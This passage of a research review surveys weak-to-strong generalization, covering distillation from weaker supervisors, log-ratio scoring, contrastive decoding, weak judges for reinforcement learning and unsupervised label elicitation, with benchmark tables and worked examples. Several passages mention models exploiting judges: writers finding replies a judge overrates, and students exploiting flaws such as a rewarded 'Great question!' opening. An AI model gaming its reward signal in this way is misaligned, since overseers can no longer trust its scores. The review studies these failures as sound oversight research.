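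Weak labels can be filtered without comparing answers. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate network to predict from the weak model's internal activations whether its label is correct, and keeps the labels that the network rates most likely to be correct. The student can then supervise a still larger model. The method still needs a definite standard of correctness for the task, because correctness is what the network is trained to predict.

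### Wrong solutions that still teach

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* that finetuning on weak models' solutions can work well even without filtering out the wrong ones. Their supervisors were small Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning to write long step-by-step solutions, and their students were larger Qwen models without that training. They compared three sets of solutions to MATH problems: all of them, only those with correct final answers, and only those with wrong ones. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks and the science benchmark GPQA.

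| Student | Supervisor | Untrained student | All solutions | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 1.5B | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7B | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 14B | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

Students that saw only solutions with wrong final answers still improved by 13 to 17 points. Such solutions can still contain correct steps, and the students seem to have learned mainly how to write out their reasoning. Whether a supervisor reasoned at length mattered more than its accuracy. On AMC, a set of competition problems, the 1.5B supervisor, which reasoned at length, scored 27.5%, while a 32B supervisor that did not scored 42.5%. Yet the 7B student reached 71.2% on MATH after learning from the 1.5B supervisor and 67.2% after learning from the 32B one.

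Yuan and colleagues describe a case in which the supervisor wrote a well-organised solution with a numerical error. The untrained student wrote 307 tokens and got the problem wrong. After training on weak solutions, it wrote 984 tokens in the supervisor's organised style and got the right answer.

This differs sharply from what Yang and colleagues found with naive finetuning. The difference may come from the supervisors, because Gemma 2B and the others had been trained on ordinary reference solutions and did not produce long reasoning for the student to learn from. Yang and colleagues also report that errors within the steps limited the improvement in their early experiments on learning from partly correct solutions.

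The experiment also relied on correct answers in ways that a supervisor of superhuman work could not. It used verifiable answers both to train the supervisors with reinforcement learning and to select their correct solutions. In the best-known result, the 7B student trained on only the correct solutions from the 1.5B supervisor and recovered 94% of the gap on MATH, measured against the same student after reinforcement learning. With all of that supervisor's solutions, the student recovered 58%.

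Training on all the solutions of a 0.5B supervisor, which scored 32.2% on MATH, lowered the student's accuracy from 60.2% to 52.0%. By the same measure, this still counts as recovering 41% of the gap.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang et al., 2026) tested how the quality of solutions affects what a model learns. The solutions did not come from weaker models, so this is not a weak-to-strong experiment. Before this training, Qwen3-14B scored 37.5% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Training on long, verified mathematics solutions raised its score to 55.1%, while training on NuminaMath, a lower-quality set of mathematics solutions, lowered it to 20.4%. Training on long solutions to a toy arithmetic game raised the original score to 43.8%, which suggests that habits such as checking and backtracking carried over from one subject to another.

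The student's own ability also mattered. Smaller models given the same long solutions improved little or got worse, and often just wrote longer answers. Even capable models wrote longer answers early in training, and their scores on several benchmarks fell before recovering. A short training run can therefore teach a student to write answers as long as its teacher's without giving it much of the teacher's skill. Training on the long solutions also had the unintended effect of making models more willing to comply with harmful requests, although the data was only mathematics.

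### Using a weak model without imitating it

Imitation can hurt a student most when the student is already better than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 to imitate a 1.5B teacher that scored 51.3%. The student wrote its own solutions, and training pushed its probability for each next token towards the teacher's. The student's score fell to about 50%.

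The teacher had itself improved from 28.5% to 51.3% through reinforcement learning, so the researchers tried to pass on only that change. They compared the teacher's probabilities before and after its reinforcement learning and applied the ratio to the student:

new student ∝ old student × (teacher after / teacher before)^(1/α)

α controls how close the student stays to its starting point. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the student has a 0.5 chance of checking its work and a 0.5 chance of carrying on, and that reinforcement learning raised the teacher's chance of checking from 0.1 to 0.3. Imitating the teacher would lower the student's chance of checking to 0.3. With α at 1, the formula instead gives checking 0.5 × (0.3 / 0.1) = 1.5 and carrying on 0.5 × (0.7 / 0.9) ≈ 0.39. Rescaling these to sum to 1 raises the student's chance of checking to about 0.79.

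The 7B student reached 63.1% with an approximate version of this rule, applied token by token. Qwen3-4B, which started far above the teacher, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The student's training used no answer key, but the teacher's reinforcement learning had used one.

Other 2026 methods also avoid copying the weak model's text. *DenoiseRL* (2026) cuts off weak models' wrong solutions partway and trains the strong model to recover from them. In *Allspark* (2026), a small trained model and a larger unchanged one take turns continuing the same reasoning, and the larger one gives the final answer.

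A student can also learn from rewards for its final answers instead of copying a supervisor's solutions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests this in three settings, with few examples, with noisy rewards, and with rewards that the model derives from its own outputs. Models whose reasoning steps logically supported their answers kept improving, while others quickly memorised the training data. Llama 3.2 3B failed in all three settings until the researchers gave it further pretraining on the subject and finetuned it on written-out reasoning.

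### Programs and interactive tasks

Matching final answers could extend to code, because even very different programs can be run on the same inputs and their outputs compared. A weak supervisor's program would pass the filter if its outputs matched those of the student's program. Programs that shared a bug would also pass, as with the shirt problem. There is less direct weak-to-strong evidence on writing code than on mathematics.

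*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* provides more evidence, from tasks in which a model acts in a simulated environment. The tasks were online shopping (WebShop), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household chores (AlfWorld). The supervisor was Llama 2 7B and the student was Llama 2 13B.

1. The supervisor learns from expert examples and then attempts each task several times. The environment gives every attempt a score.
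2. The attempts form a tree. If two attempts take the same action in a similar situation, they share a branch, and they split where their actions differ.
3. A search algorithm explores the tree, mostly following branches that scored well but also trying ones it has visited less.
4. The search produces one good path for each task, and the student learns to imitate it.

In step 3, the algorithm chooses the branch with the highest value of r + γ√(log C / c), where r is the branch's average score, c is how many times the search has visited it, C is the total number of visits and γ sets how much the search explores. Suppose γ is 1 and there have been four visits. Branch A averages 0.6 after three visits, and branch B averages 0.5 after one. Their values are about 1.28 and 1.68, so the search tries B next. When the search finishes, it builds the path from the branches with the best averages.

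| Model | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor, trained on expert examples | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong model, trained on expert examples | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Strong model, trained on paths from the tree | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Strong model, trained on expert examples and then to prefer them to its own attempts | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

These are average rewards out of 100. In all three environments, the student that learned from a weaker model's attempts beat the same model trained on correct examples. PGR is about 2.5, 1.4 and 1.9 when the ceiling is the model trained on correct examples, and about 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9 when it is the stronger ceiling in the last row.

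Failed attempts helped because the tree showed where they went wrong. In a separate test on AlfWorld with Llama 3 8B, training on expert examples gave a score of 59.7. Preference training on random pairs of good and bad attempts raised this to 60.4, pairs that split from a shared beginning gave 61.9, and the search gave 65.7. Adding attempts improved the AlfWorld score up to about seven per task, after which it began to fall.

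The weak model had to find some good actions but never had to recognise them, because the environment scored every attempt. A human supervising superhuman work would have no such scorer. The result shows that a weak model can explore usefully for a stronger one, but it gives little evidence about whether the weak model's judgment would be good enough.

Some recent work on agents also limits what the student can do at each step. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) notes that agent training usually has the student imitate a strong teacher's full text. Its model instead picks one of 21 specialised agents at each step, and it learns only from sequences that an outside program has confirmed end in a valid plan. This turns a long task into a series of fixed-label choices whose final result can be checked.

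Agents may also benefit from flawed records that have not all been checked this way. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) lets agents read records of earlier attempts while they work, and often finds gains even when the records are imperfect or come from the agent's own failures. Reading a record doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't overwrite existing skill the way naive finetuning did on GSM8K.

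### A short answer at the end

In each of the main experiments, something other than the supervisor's own opinion of its reasoning decided what was worth learning.

| Work | What decided which work was good | Needed correct answers for that |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The supervisor's and student's final answers matched | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Most of the sampled final answers matched | No |
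| Yuan and colleagues, best version | The final answer was correct | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | The teacher's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers | Yes |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* | The environment scored each attempt | Yes, or a scorer that plays the same role |

The first two methods match answers without an answer key, so they are the closest to the problem that weak-to-strong research is meant to address. They still need a final answer short enough to compare. For example, two solutions to the roommates problem can use different words and algebra but both end in 25.

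Researchers can even use agreement to choose worked examples without any supervisor. In *Zero-to-Strong Generalization*, Liu, Chao and colleagues (2024) first showed a model a few worked examples whose reasoning was out of order. The model solved each training problem ten times, and the researchers took its most common final answer and recorded how many solutions agreed with it. They used the problems with the most agreement as the next round's examples and repeated the process.

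On two sets of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B averaged 38.9% with the scrambled examples, 64.2% after this process, and 62.2% with correct examples. Mistral 7B scored 49.0% after the process, compared with 53.4% with correct examples. The process failed when the first examples were irrelevant to the problems, so the model needed some indication of the task but not a supervisor that could solve it. Some of the gains in weak-to-strong mathematics may therefore come from the student agreeing with itself rather than from the supervisor's knowledge.

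Liu and colleagues limit their method to tasks with a single correct answer. They say it does not apply to open-ended tasks such as story writing, because they cannot determine how confident the model is in what it has written.

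## Do the gains survive in free text with no single right answer?

Advice, summaries and explanations have no final answer that two models could compare, so the filters that helped in mathematics don't work on them. Researchers have mainly had the student either imitate the weak model's text or learn only from how training changed the weak model. Students that imitated the text usually got worse or barely improved. Students that learned from the change scored higher, but mostly according to AI judges, and in the one study that also used tests with an answer key, they did no better on those tests.

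### A pilot study that was mostly about labels

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, aimed to extend the experiment beyond classification. They used very small models, GPT-1 and two sizes of GPT-2. Two of their three tasks still had yes-or-no labels. In the safety task, the model decided whether a user's request was unsafe, and in the legal task, whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question.

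On safety, the supervisor scored 72.5%, the student 75.0% and the ceiling model 86.3%, which gives a PGR of 0.18. Training several supervisors and letting them vote raised the student's score to 75.4%, but PGR fell slightly, to 0.17, because the supervisors' score rose more than the student's.

Only the toxicity task required the student to write. The models continued sentences taken from the web, and Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector, scored the results. The supervisor averaged 0.259, the student 0.222 and the ceiling model 0.200, where lower is better. Ye and colleagues report a PGR of 0.373, but these averages give 0.037 / 0.059, or about 0.63. The reported 0.373 matches the share of the gap that the student did not close.

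A bigger doubt is that text can become less toxic by no longer making sense. In one sample output, the student's continuation of a sentence about virtual-reality sickness includes the words "i am a black knight in the face of the world". The detector gave it 0.455, against 0.505 for the supervisor's continuation. The lower score does not show that the student learned to write a harmless and useful reply.

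### Imitating the supervisor's text

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) designed a task that separates a supervisor's style from its competence. They told four small models to answer questions like a pirate, then finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini on the answers. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon 7B answered in pirate style that it was John Wayne, when it was actually Paul Newman.

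At test time, the students got no instruction to talk like a pirate. GPT-4o scored their answers from 1 to 10, separately for content and style, and the researchers averaged ten scores for each. The naively finetuned students scored well below the untrained model on content, and the gap was larger when the supervisor's answers were worse. For example, when asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", GPT-3.5 listed "conduct", "construct" and others before training. After training on Falcon's answers, it told the user, in pirate style, to come up with the words and gave none itself.

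Somerstep and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, naive finetuning cannot remove a supervisor's systematic errors. The model treats an answer as a number and the untrained student as a mixture of several "concepts", such as personas. The supervisor uses the right concept but gets the numbers systematically wrong. Finetuning leaves the student somewhere between its supervisor and its own starting point, and

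student's error ≥ [1 / (1 + η)]² · E_weak + [η / (1 + η)]² · E_start

Here E_weak and E_start are the squared errors of the supervisor and of the untrained student, and η measures how strongly training holds the student near its starting point. The full bound has another term, which can only raise it. If E_weak is 0.4 and E_start is 0.6, the bound is above zero for every η. It is 0.4 when η is 0, at least 0.25 when η is 1, and close to 0.6 when η is very large.

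The bound allows the student to outperform its supervisor, so it is consistent with the gains on fixed labels. But it rules out reaching the correct answer by training on weak data, however much there is. Random errors, by contrast, average out with enough data, as in the 2023 tests with randomly flipped labels. The proof covers linear functions that output a number, so it applies to written replies only by analogy.

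### Letting the student rewrite the weak text

The same researchers propose refinement, in which the strong model rewrites the training data before learning from it.

1. The weak supervisor answers a set of questions in the desired style.
2. The researchers put some of these answers in the strong model's prompt as examples.
3. The strong model answers the remaining questions itself, following the examples.
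4. The researchers finetune the strong model on its own new answers.

When its prompt contained examples written in pirate style, GPT-3.5 answered the Billy the Kid question in the same style and named Paul Newman. The style came from the supervisor and the fact from the model's own knowledge.

In the simplified model, the error from using a wrong concept shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−nρ), where n is the number of examples and ρ is smaller for a worse supervisor. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the strong model starts out nine times as likely to use its ordinary persona as the pirate one. The term for the wrong persona is then 9 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.06 with ten examples and about 0.0004 with twenty.

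Somerstep and colleagues compared refinement with two ideas from the 2023 experiment, using GPT-4o mini as the student. For bootstrapping, they put GPT-3.5 Turbo between the weak model and the student. They could not use the confidence loss without access to the model's weights, so they gave the student two answers to each training question, the supervisor's and the student's own. The table shows GPT-4o's scores, averaged over the four supervisors, on two sets of 100 questions.

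| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Weak answers mixed with the student's own | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Bootstrapping transferred the pirate style, but the student lost much of its accuracy. Mixing the answers preserved accuracy but transferred little of the style. Refinement gave the best balance, though on AlpacaEval it transferred less style than bootstrapping, and with Falcon as the supervisor the style score was only 4.1.

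The researchers found a similar pattern when weak models taught GPT models to explain science with analogies, a skill people might want from a system that knows more than they do. In mathematics, where an answer key exists, naive finetuning often lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy and refinement raised it, but GPT-4o mini gained little from either.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) show in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that refinement also leaves an error that more data will not remove. The strong model has to infer the supervisor's concept from the examples, and it usually keeps some probability on the wrong concepts. The inference can be poor when the supervisor distorts the concept in a way the strong model does not expect. In a persona test with GPT-4o mini, refinement preserved accuracy but only partly passed on the persona.

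Their alternative uses the weak text only to choose among the strong model's own replies. They sampled many replies from the strong model, clustered them and finetuned the model on the cluster most similar to the weak text. The model learned the persona and lost no accuracy. The procedure assumes that the strong model already uses the desired persona in some of its replies, and the researchers describe it as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

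### Scoring a reply by what training changed

A weak model can also supply a signal through the difference that training made in it. Take a small model before and after preference training. For any candidate reply y, made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, compute

score = Σₜ [log p_tuned(yₜ) − log p_untuned(yₜ)]

where each probability depends on the request and on the reply so far. The score is positive if training made the reply more likely. If the training was optimal, the score also equals the reward that the small model learned from, apart from a scale factor and a constant for each request.

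Suppose a user says that a landlord has kept their deposit and asks what to do. The table splits two candidate replies into three pieces each and multiplies the pieces' made-up probabilities.

| Reply | Untuned weak model | Tuned weak model | Tuned / untuned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Forget it, / landlords / always win." | 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.02 | 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.005 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
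| B: "Ask / in writing / for an itemised list." | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0001 | 0.10 × 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.0012 | 12 | 2.48 |

Even after training, the weak model is about four times as likely to write A as B, so a student that imitated its text would see the bad advice more often than the good advice. But the log-ratio score is clearly higher for B, because training made the weak model more likely to write B and less likely to write A.

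Mistakes that training left unchanged cancel out of the score. If Falcon had given "John Wayne" a probability of 0.6 both before and after training, the name would add log 1 = 0. This would neither push the student to repeat the mistake nor help correct it. Feng and colleagues used the same ratio in mathematics to pass on a teacher's improvement without the teacher's weaknesses.

The score also rewards any bad habits that training introduced. Suppose preference training raised the weak model's chance of opening with "Great question!" from 0.01 to 0.20. Every reply with that opening then gains log 20, or about 3.0, which is more than B gained from all of its advice. Such flaws matter more when a student is heavily optimized for the score, because it may learn to exploit them.

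### Steering a large model while it writes

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the log-ratio score without training the large model. The large model starts several replies and writes a few short continuations of each. The pair of small models scores every partial reply, and the search keeps the best ones and repeats. In one version, it keeps four partial replies and tries four five-token continuations of each, so it chooses four out of 16 in every round. The large model writes every word, so the small models can influence only which partial replies the search keeps.

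The researchers trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts, then used it to guide models of up to 8 billion parameters. Most of the larger models already summarised better than the trained GPT-2, but its guidance still improved them nearly as much as finetuning them directly. The search also produced better summaries than generating 16 complete ones and choosing the one with the highest log-ratio score.

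They then tried general requests from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a judge compares a model's reply with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Guidance from Zephyr 7B, whose own win rate was about 10%, raised the win rate of Llama 3 70B Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. The gain for Llama is equivalent to winning on about 28 more prompts. These rates are corrected for length because judges tend to prefer longer replies.

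### Training on contrastive text

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses the same difference to produce better training text. Its technique, contrastive decoding, makes the weak model favour words that training made more likely. At each step, it chooses the next word by the weight

p_tuned / p_untuned^(1 − α)

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1, this is ordinary writing by the tuned model, and at α = 0, only the ratio counts. Suppose that after "You should", the tuned model gives "call" a probability of 0.5 and "write" 0.3, while the untuned model gave them 0.6 and 0.1. With α at 0.5, the weights are 0.5 / √0.6 ≈ 0.65 and 0.3 / √0.1 ≈ 0.95, so the weak model chooses "write".

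A very rare word whose probability rose from one in a hundred million to one in a thousand would have a weight of 10 and beat both. To prevent this, the method ignores any word with less than a tenth of the tuned model's highest probability at that step.

The student first learns to imitate the contrastive replies. It then writes its own reply to each request, and preference training teaches it to prefer the contrastive reply to its own. The justification is a proof that the contrastive replies score higher on the weak model's log ratio, but a higher score does not guarantee a better reply.

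The researchers used 3-billion-parameter supervisors with 7- and 8-billion-parameter students. The table averages four win rates from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests. Each win rate is the percentage of replies that GPT-4 preferred to those of a GPT-4 reference model.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Imitating the untuned weak model | 23.4 | 14.1 |
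| Imitating the tuned weak model | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Weak supervision with the confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Imitating contrastive replies | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Both contrastive stages | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Imitating ordinary weak text either hurt results considerably or improved them by less than a point. The contrastive method gained 15 to 18 points, with larger gains when supervisor and student were closer in size. It also worked when the two came from different model families. WeakTeacher, the best competing method tested, reached 43.5 and 32.6. The study trained no ceiling model, so PGR cannot be calculated.

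The "weak" supervisors were not clearly weak on these benchmarks. A Qwen 3B model given the same kind of preference training averaged 37.8, higher than the untrained 7B student. The method needs no reward model while the student trains, but the supervisor's own training used one with 8 billion parameters to rank five candidate replies to each request. Much of the signal therefore came from a model at least as large as the student and reached the student through the small model.

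Weak-to-strong preference optimisation (WSPO) trains the large model directly to reproduce the change that training made in the weak model. In the same comparison it scored only 25.6 and 18.1, below the untrained students. However, WSPO was designed to use responses from an outside, annotated dataset, and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* replaced these with the weak model's own text to keep the comparison fair. The paper acknowledges that this lowers WSPO's performance, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the method works as designed.

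### What the judges measured

For the summaries, Zhou and colleagues used the same reward model to create the preference data that trained GPT-2 and to score the final summaries. This cleanly tests whether a small model can pass a preference on to a large one, but it cannot show whether people would find the summaries better, because any flaw in the reward model would affect both the training and the test. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the opponent.

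In the contrastive study, correcting for length removed about half of the Qwen student's gain on AlpacaEval. Its raw win rate rose by 21.7 points, from 30.2% to 51.9%, while its length-corrected win rate rose by 10.7 points. For Llama, the raw gain was 13.1 points and the corrected gain was 10.2. The corrected gains are still large, but the correction covers only length, and a judge may have other preferences that nobody has corrected for.

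*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* is the only one of these studies that supports its main results with human evaluation. Raters judged a 10% portion, and GPT-5 repeated the comparison.

| Judge | Qwen2.5 7B, before and after | Llama 3 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.2 → 52.7 | 26.5 → 41.6 |
| GPT-5 | 30.0 → 47.3 | 21.2 → 36.6 |
| Human raters | 38.3 → 55.2 | 29.4 → 44.1 |

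All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, so the gain is unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4. The human check is hard to assess, though, because the paper doesn't report how many people took part, what instructions they had or how often they agreed. People and AI judges also both tend to like long, well-organised replies, which could explain why their rankings match.

Tests with an answer key give a more independent check. The researchers tested the trained students on seven benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Imitating weak text lowered the Qwen student's accuracy on the MMLU exam questions from 71.8% to 67.6%, and on the GSM8K word problems from 80.4% to 75.3%. With the contrastive method, the student's win rate rose by half, but both accuracy scores stayed within half a point of their starting values, and no benchmark rose by as much as a point.

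### Correcting mistakes or learning a style

Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has happened only if the weakly supervised model beats the same strong model without weak supervision, a comparison that PGR does not include. Naive imitation of weak text mostly fails their standard, while the contrastive method and the search meet it, according to their judges' scores.

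In the pirate task, the refined student avoided its supervisor's factual mistakes. It could do so because the researchers had made the facts independent of the lesson, so the student could ignore everything in the weak answers except the style. The task was not designed to show what happens when the supervisor is wrong about the lesson itself, for example when it teaches flattery instead of politeness. Refinement would then treat flattery as the concept to learn, and the student would reproduce it more fluently.

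The log ratio has a similar weakness. The contrastively trained Qwen student scored well above a 3B model with preference training, at 52.7 against 37.8, so it did more than copy. But it moved further in the direction set by the weak model's training. If that direction included a bias toward long lists, a better student would have acquired more of that bias too.

The sample replies show both possibilities. When asked what Kevlar is made of, the untrained Qwen student named hexamethylenediamine, an ingredient of nylon, while the trained student correctly named para-phenylenediamine. This looks like a real correction, but of the student's own mistake rather than its supervisor's, and one reply cannot show whether the student learned the right chemical from the weak supervisor's text or already knew it. When asked "Who wears short shorts?", the untrained Llama student gave a one-line joke, while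 the trained student interpreted the phrase in three ways, listed four groups of people and offered to clarify further.

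## Can a weakly trained judge be used to train a writer?

Students that imitate a weaker model's text tend to pick up its faults. The weaker model could instead supply simple labels, such as "reply A is better than reply B", to train a strong model as a judge. Researchers could then train a writer to produce replies that this judge scores highly. This is the main answer to the objection that fixed-label experiments are too narrow. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* focuses on classification for this reason, since reinforcement learning can use a good classifier to improve open-ended writing.

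### From labels to finished text

The argument needs four links to hold.

| Link | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The weak supervisor compares pairs of replies | It picks the wrong reply for a systematic reason, such as length |
| Reward model | The strong model learns from the labels to give any reply a score | It learns the quirks of one dataset and misjudges other kinds of reply |
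| Reinforcement learning | The writer produces replies, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely | The writer finds replies that the judge overrates |
| Output | People use the finished text | Nobody can tell whether the text is as good as its score |

The second link takes the work from fixed labels to open-ended text. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two replies, its probability that A is better is

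σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 that the first reply is preferred. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the weak labels, and the model can then score a reply of any length. But the labels only compare replies in the dataset, so they don't establish how good a reply with a score of 2 is, or what score a very different reply should get.

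Burns and colleagues tested only the first two links and left the third for future work. The agents run by Wen and colleagues brought PGR close to 1 on chat preferences, but they also trained only judges.

### Judges on unfamiliar text

A writer in training soon produces text unlike the replies its judge learned from, so the judge must also be accurate on unfamiliar text. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tests this accuracy without training a writer. The researchers used small Llama and Qwen models to supervise 8-billion-parameter students on one dataset of helpfulness or harmlessness preferences, then tested the students on other datasets about the same quality.

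A Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data with naive finetuning beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on that data but by only 0.52 points on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. A student trained on a third dataset with the confidence loss had a PGR of about 15, mostly because the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling was tiny. On Anthropic's data, the same student scored 0.39 points below its supervisor.

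The researchers' remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the student for moving its internal representations of the replies away from those of the pretrained model:

loss = loss on the weak labels + λ · (distance from the pretrained representations)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one setting this raised the gain on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. It did not always work, and one Qwen student still finished 2.61 points below its supervisor on unfamiliar data. All of these datasets also contain ordinary replies that nobody had optimised to please the judge, so they are an easier test than reinforcement learning.

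### Judges trained on easy problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained judges on easy mathematics problems and used them to guide answers to hard ones. Of the five difficulty levels in the MATH competition problems, the models learned from correct solutions at levels 1 to 3 and saw only the questions at levels 4 and 5. A weak supervisor instead labels every problem and is often wrong, but in both cases the student has no reliable supervision on the hard problems.

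The writers were Llemma models with 7 and 34 billion parameters, which had extra pretraining on mathematics. Judges of the same two sizes scored long solutions but learned from yes-or-no labels, some on whether a step was correct and some on whether the final answer was.

The simplest way to use such a judge is best-of-n, which samples n solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Weighted voting instead adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose four solutions to the roommates problem reach 25 and score 0.6 each, while one reaches 15 and scores 0.9. Best-of-n returns 15, but weighted voting returns 25 because the scores for 25 add up to 2.4.

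The 34B writer solved 52.5% of 500 test problems with 1,024 samples per problem and a judge trained on easy problems. Majority voting over 256 samples from a writer of the same size, also trained only on easy problems, solved 46.0%. The judges' advantage over majority voting was larger on hard problems. A 7B judge also improved the 34B writer, which is the study's closest test of a weak judge guiding a stronger writer.

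Weighted voting usually beat best-of-n. Sun and colleagues suggest that the judge was not good enough, so best-of-n picked solutions the judge had overrated. But weighted voting adds up scores for each final answer, and advice and essays have no final answer, so only best-of-n carries over to them directly.

Sun and colleagues conclude that judges generalise from easy to hard problems better than writers do. Their evidence is indirect, because it shows that a judge helps a writer trained on easy problems, and helps more when the problems are hard, but does not measure the two skills on a common scale. The writers also generalised well in one sense, since a 7B writer trained only on easy problems solved 12.2% of the hard ones, compared with 9.9% for a writer trained on all levels. Both did poorly on hard problems, and more training data of the same kind did not help.

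The researchers then trained the 7B writers by reinforcement learning, mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method. The table shows accuracy on easy and hard test problems for two sources of training solutions, PRM800K and MetaMath.

| Reward during training | PRM800K, easy | PRM800K, hard | MetaMath, easy | MetaMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
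| Correct answers, easy problems only | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Correct answers, all problems | 42.0% | 10.7% | 50.8% | 13.4% |
| Judge's scores on all problems, plus correct answers on easy ones | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

Training with the judge's scores gave the best result in every column, better even than training on correct answers to the hard problems. But the gains on hard problems were very small. Judging from the percentages, there were 262 hard test problems, so the judge-trained writers solved 39 instead of 32 with PRM800K and 42 instead of 39 with MetaMath. In both cases, they solved two more hard problems than writers rewarded only for correct answers on easy problems. Most of the improvement came on easy problems, where the training also used correct answers.

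In one variant, which used preference training instead of PPO on the MetaMath data, adding hard problems that only the judge could score lowered accuracy on hard test problems from 16.0% to 10.7%. The researchers decided when to stop each run by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels, which a real supervisor could not do.

### A chat assistant trained without human labels

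*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* goes from two-way labels to a general assistant. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), replaces the weak supervisor with the pretrained model's own idea of which labels belong together. It searches for labels that maximise

score = α · (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability is the sum, over all items, of the log probability the model assigns to each item's label given all the other labels. α sets the weight of this sum. An example of a contradiction is labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

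The researchers illustrate the idea with statements such as "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". If the first is labelled true, a model that understands harmlessness can easily predict that the second is also true. Labelling one true and the other false would make each label harder to predict.

1. Give eight items random labels.
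2. Pick another item and let the model label it, with the labels so far in its prompt.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

A Llama model trained on the final labels reached 77.0% accuracy at marking solutions to GSM8K problems, compared with 78.1% for one trained on correct labels. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On pairs of chat replies, training on the final labels gave 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from human annotators. Labels with the same accuracy but random errors gave substantially worse results, so the judge's training depends on which labels are wrong as well as on how many.

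For the assistant, the researchers built 5,000 pairs of replies and had the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label which reply in each was more helpful, harmless and honest. The pairs were too long to fit together in one prompt, so the researchers divided them into groups and relabelled each group with a copy of the model finetuned on the other groups. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used it in 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on tasks that included mathematics, coding and instruction following. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

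The two assistants scored about the same on average. The unsupervised one did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, at 2.5 times the speed on two sets of chat prompts.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of paired replies, the unsupervised reward model averaged 0.79, and the one trained on human labels did better overall. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the human-supervised model reached 0.66, while most of the others performed close to chance. Yet the assistant trained with the unsupervised reward model did better on chat than the one trained with the human-supervised model.

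One possible explanation is that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to what a writer learns from a judge. Another is that the final scores were not very reliable, because they came from a third reward model, the production one for Claude 4 Opus, and no people rated the replies. If the unsupervised judge and the Opus reward model gave high scores to the same kinds of reply, the assistant would score well by learning to write them. The unsupervised assistant fell behind in mathematics and code, the domains where a wrong answer is easiest to recognise.

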